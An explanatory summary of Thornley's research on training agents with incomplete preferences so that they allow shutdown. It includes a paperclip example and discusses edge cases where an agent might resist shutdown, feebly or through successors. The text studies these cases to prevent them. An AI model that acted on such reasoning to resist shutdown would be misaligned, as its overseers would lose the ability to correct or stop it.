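At a minimum, an agent's makers need to be able to switch it off. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) summarises two theorems about this, one from a 2015 paper by Soares and others and one from Thornley's own earlier work. They show that, under certain conditions that look harmless, an agent will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down. Both theorems assume that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that whenever it lacks a preference between two options, making either one better or worse in its eyes creates a preference. Suppose such an agent values a short life and a long life exactly equally. If the long life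 improves slightly, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown. If the long life gets slightly worse, the agent may try to bring shutdown about.

The theorems don't show that every agent will resist its makers, and they don't cover agents with incomplete preferences. But an agent that gives every option an expected value of U has complete preferences, because it can compare any two options by those values, and if two options are tied, any change in the value of one breaks the tie.

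Thornley therefore proposes to train agents whose preferences are incomplete. He calls a possible life of the agent a *trajectory* and measures its length by the number of time steps before shutdown. His agents have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but no preference between trajectories of different lengths. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

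No single utility function can represent an agent that lacks preferences between trajectories of different lengths. Let X be a short trajectory, Y a long one, and Y⁺ an improved version of Y. The agent has no preference between X and Y or between X and Y⁺, but it prefers Y⁺ to Y. X would therefore need the same utility as both Y and Y⁺, while Y⁺ would need a higher utility than Y, which is impossible. A designer who wants this safeguard must give up having the agent maximise a single utility function.

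In real choices the agent is never certain when it will shut down, so each action gives some probability to several lengths. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that wants only paperclips and can either allow shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of resources on resisting it:

| | Total if it shuts down after one step | Total if it shuts down after two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
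| **Allow** | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| **Resist** | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent resists shutdown if it maximises the expected total. Thornley's agent compares the two actions within each column and finds that allowing shutdown is better in both. It has no preference between the columns, so it won't give up a paperclip to change the odds of ending up in one or the other.

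The general condition, *Neutrality*, applies to two options that give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. If the agent prefers the first option given at least one of those lengths, and likes it at least as much given each of the others, then it always chooses the first. Thornley derives this from the absence of preferences between lengths and the assumption that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between things it has no preference between. He also assumes that an agent never picks an option if it prefers another available one. It follows that the agent won't resist shutdown if, for each way of resisting, there is an option that allows shutdown and meets Neutrality's conditions for being chosen over it.

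Thornley thinks nearly all situations are like this, because resisting uses time and energy that the agent could have spent on its goal. One exception he discusses is that an agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only off switch because the site is convenient, which a second switch elsewhere would probably solve. Another is that the agent might treat successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose surviving after resisting would show that it can make 10 paperclips in the second step. Resisting then yields 0 paperclips instead of 1 in the first column, but 10 instead of 3 in the second, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley replies that succeeding with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist only feebly. In his example, feeble resistance raises its chance of surviving the first step from 10% to 10.01%.

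To make the agent useful as well, Thornley extends the condition so that the agent adds up its expected utility given each length and ignores how probable the lengths are. Suppose one plan earns the agent's user $1 at once, and another earns nothing at first and $3 in the second step. The totals across the two lengths are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second plan. It would do so even if it had a 99% chance of shutting down before the $3 arrived, when the second plan would earn 3 cents on average and the first would earn a dollar. Designers can reduce such losses by training the agent to give less weight to longer lengths. But if paperclips counted equally at both lengths, the agent in the previous example would resist under this rule, because 0 + 10 is more than 1 + 3.

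In 2025, Thornley and colleagues tested a training method on simple reinforcement learning agents. They gave the agents less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and the agents learned to vary the length at random. They have not shown that the method works on an agent that reasons about its own code or bargains with its predictors.

Shutdown would let the makers replace a faulty decision theory, as long as they noticed the fault. It would not undo commitments the agent had already made or stop successors the agent had already built. Thornley expects most successors to be copies, which would also allow shutdown. To build a successor that resisted shutdown, the agent would have to train it and make sure it shared the agent's goals, which is itself an alignment problem.
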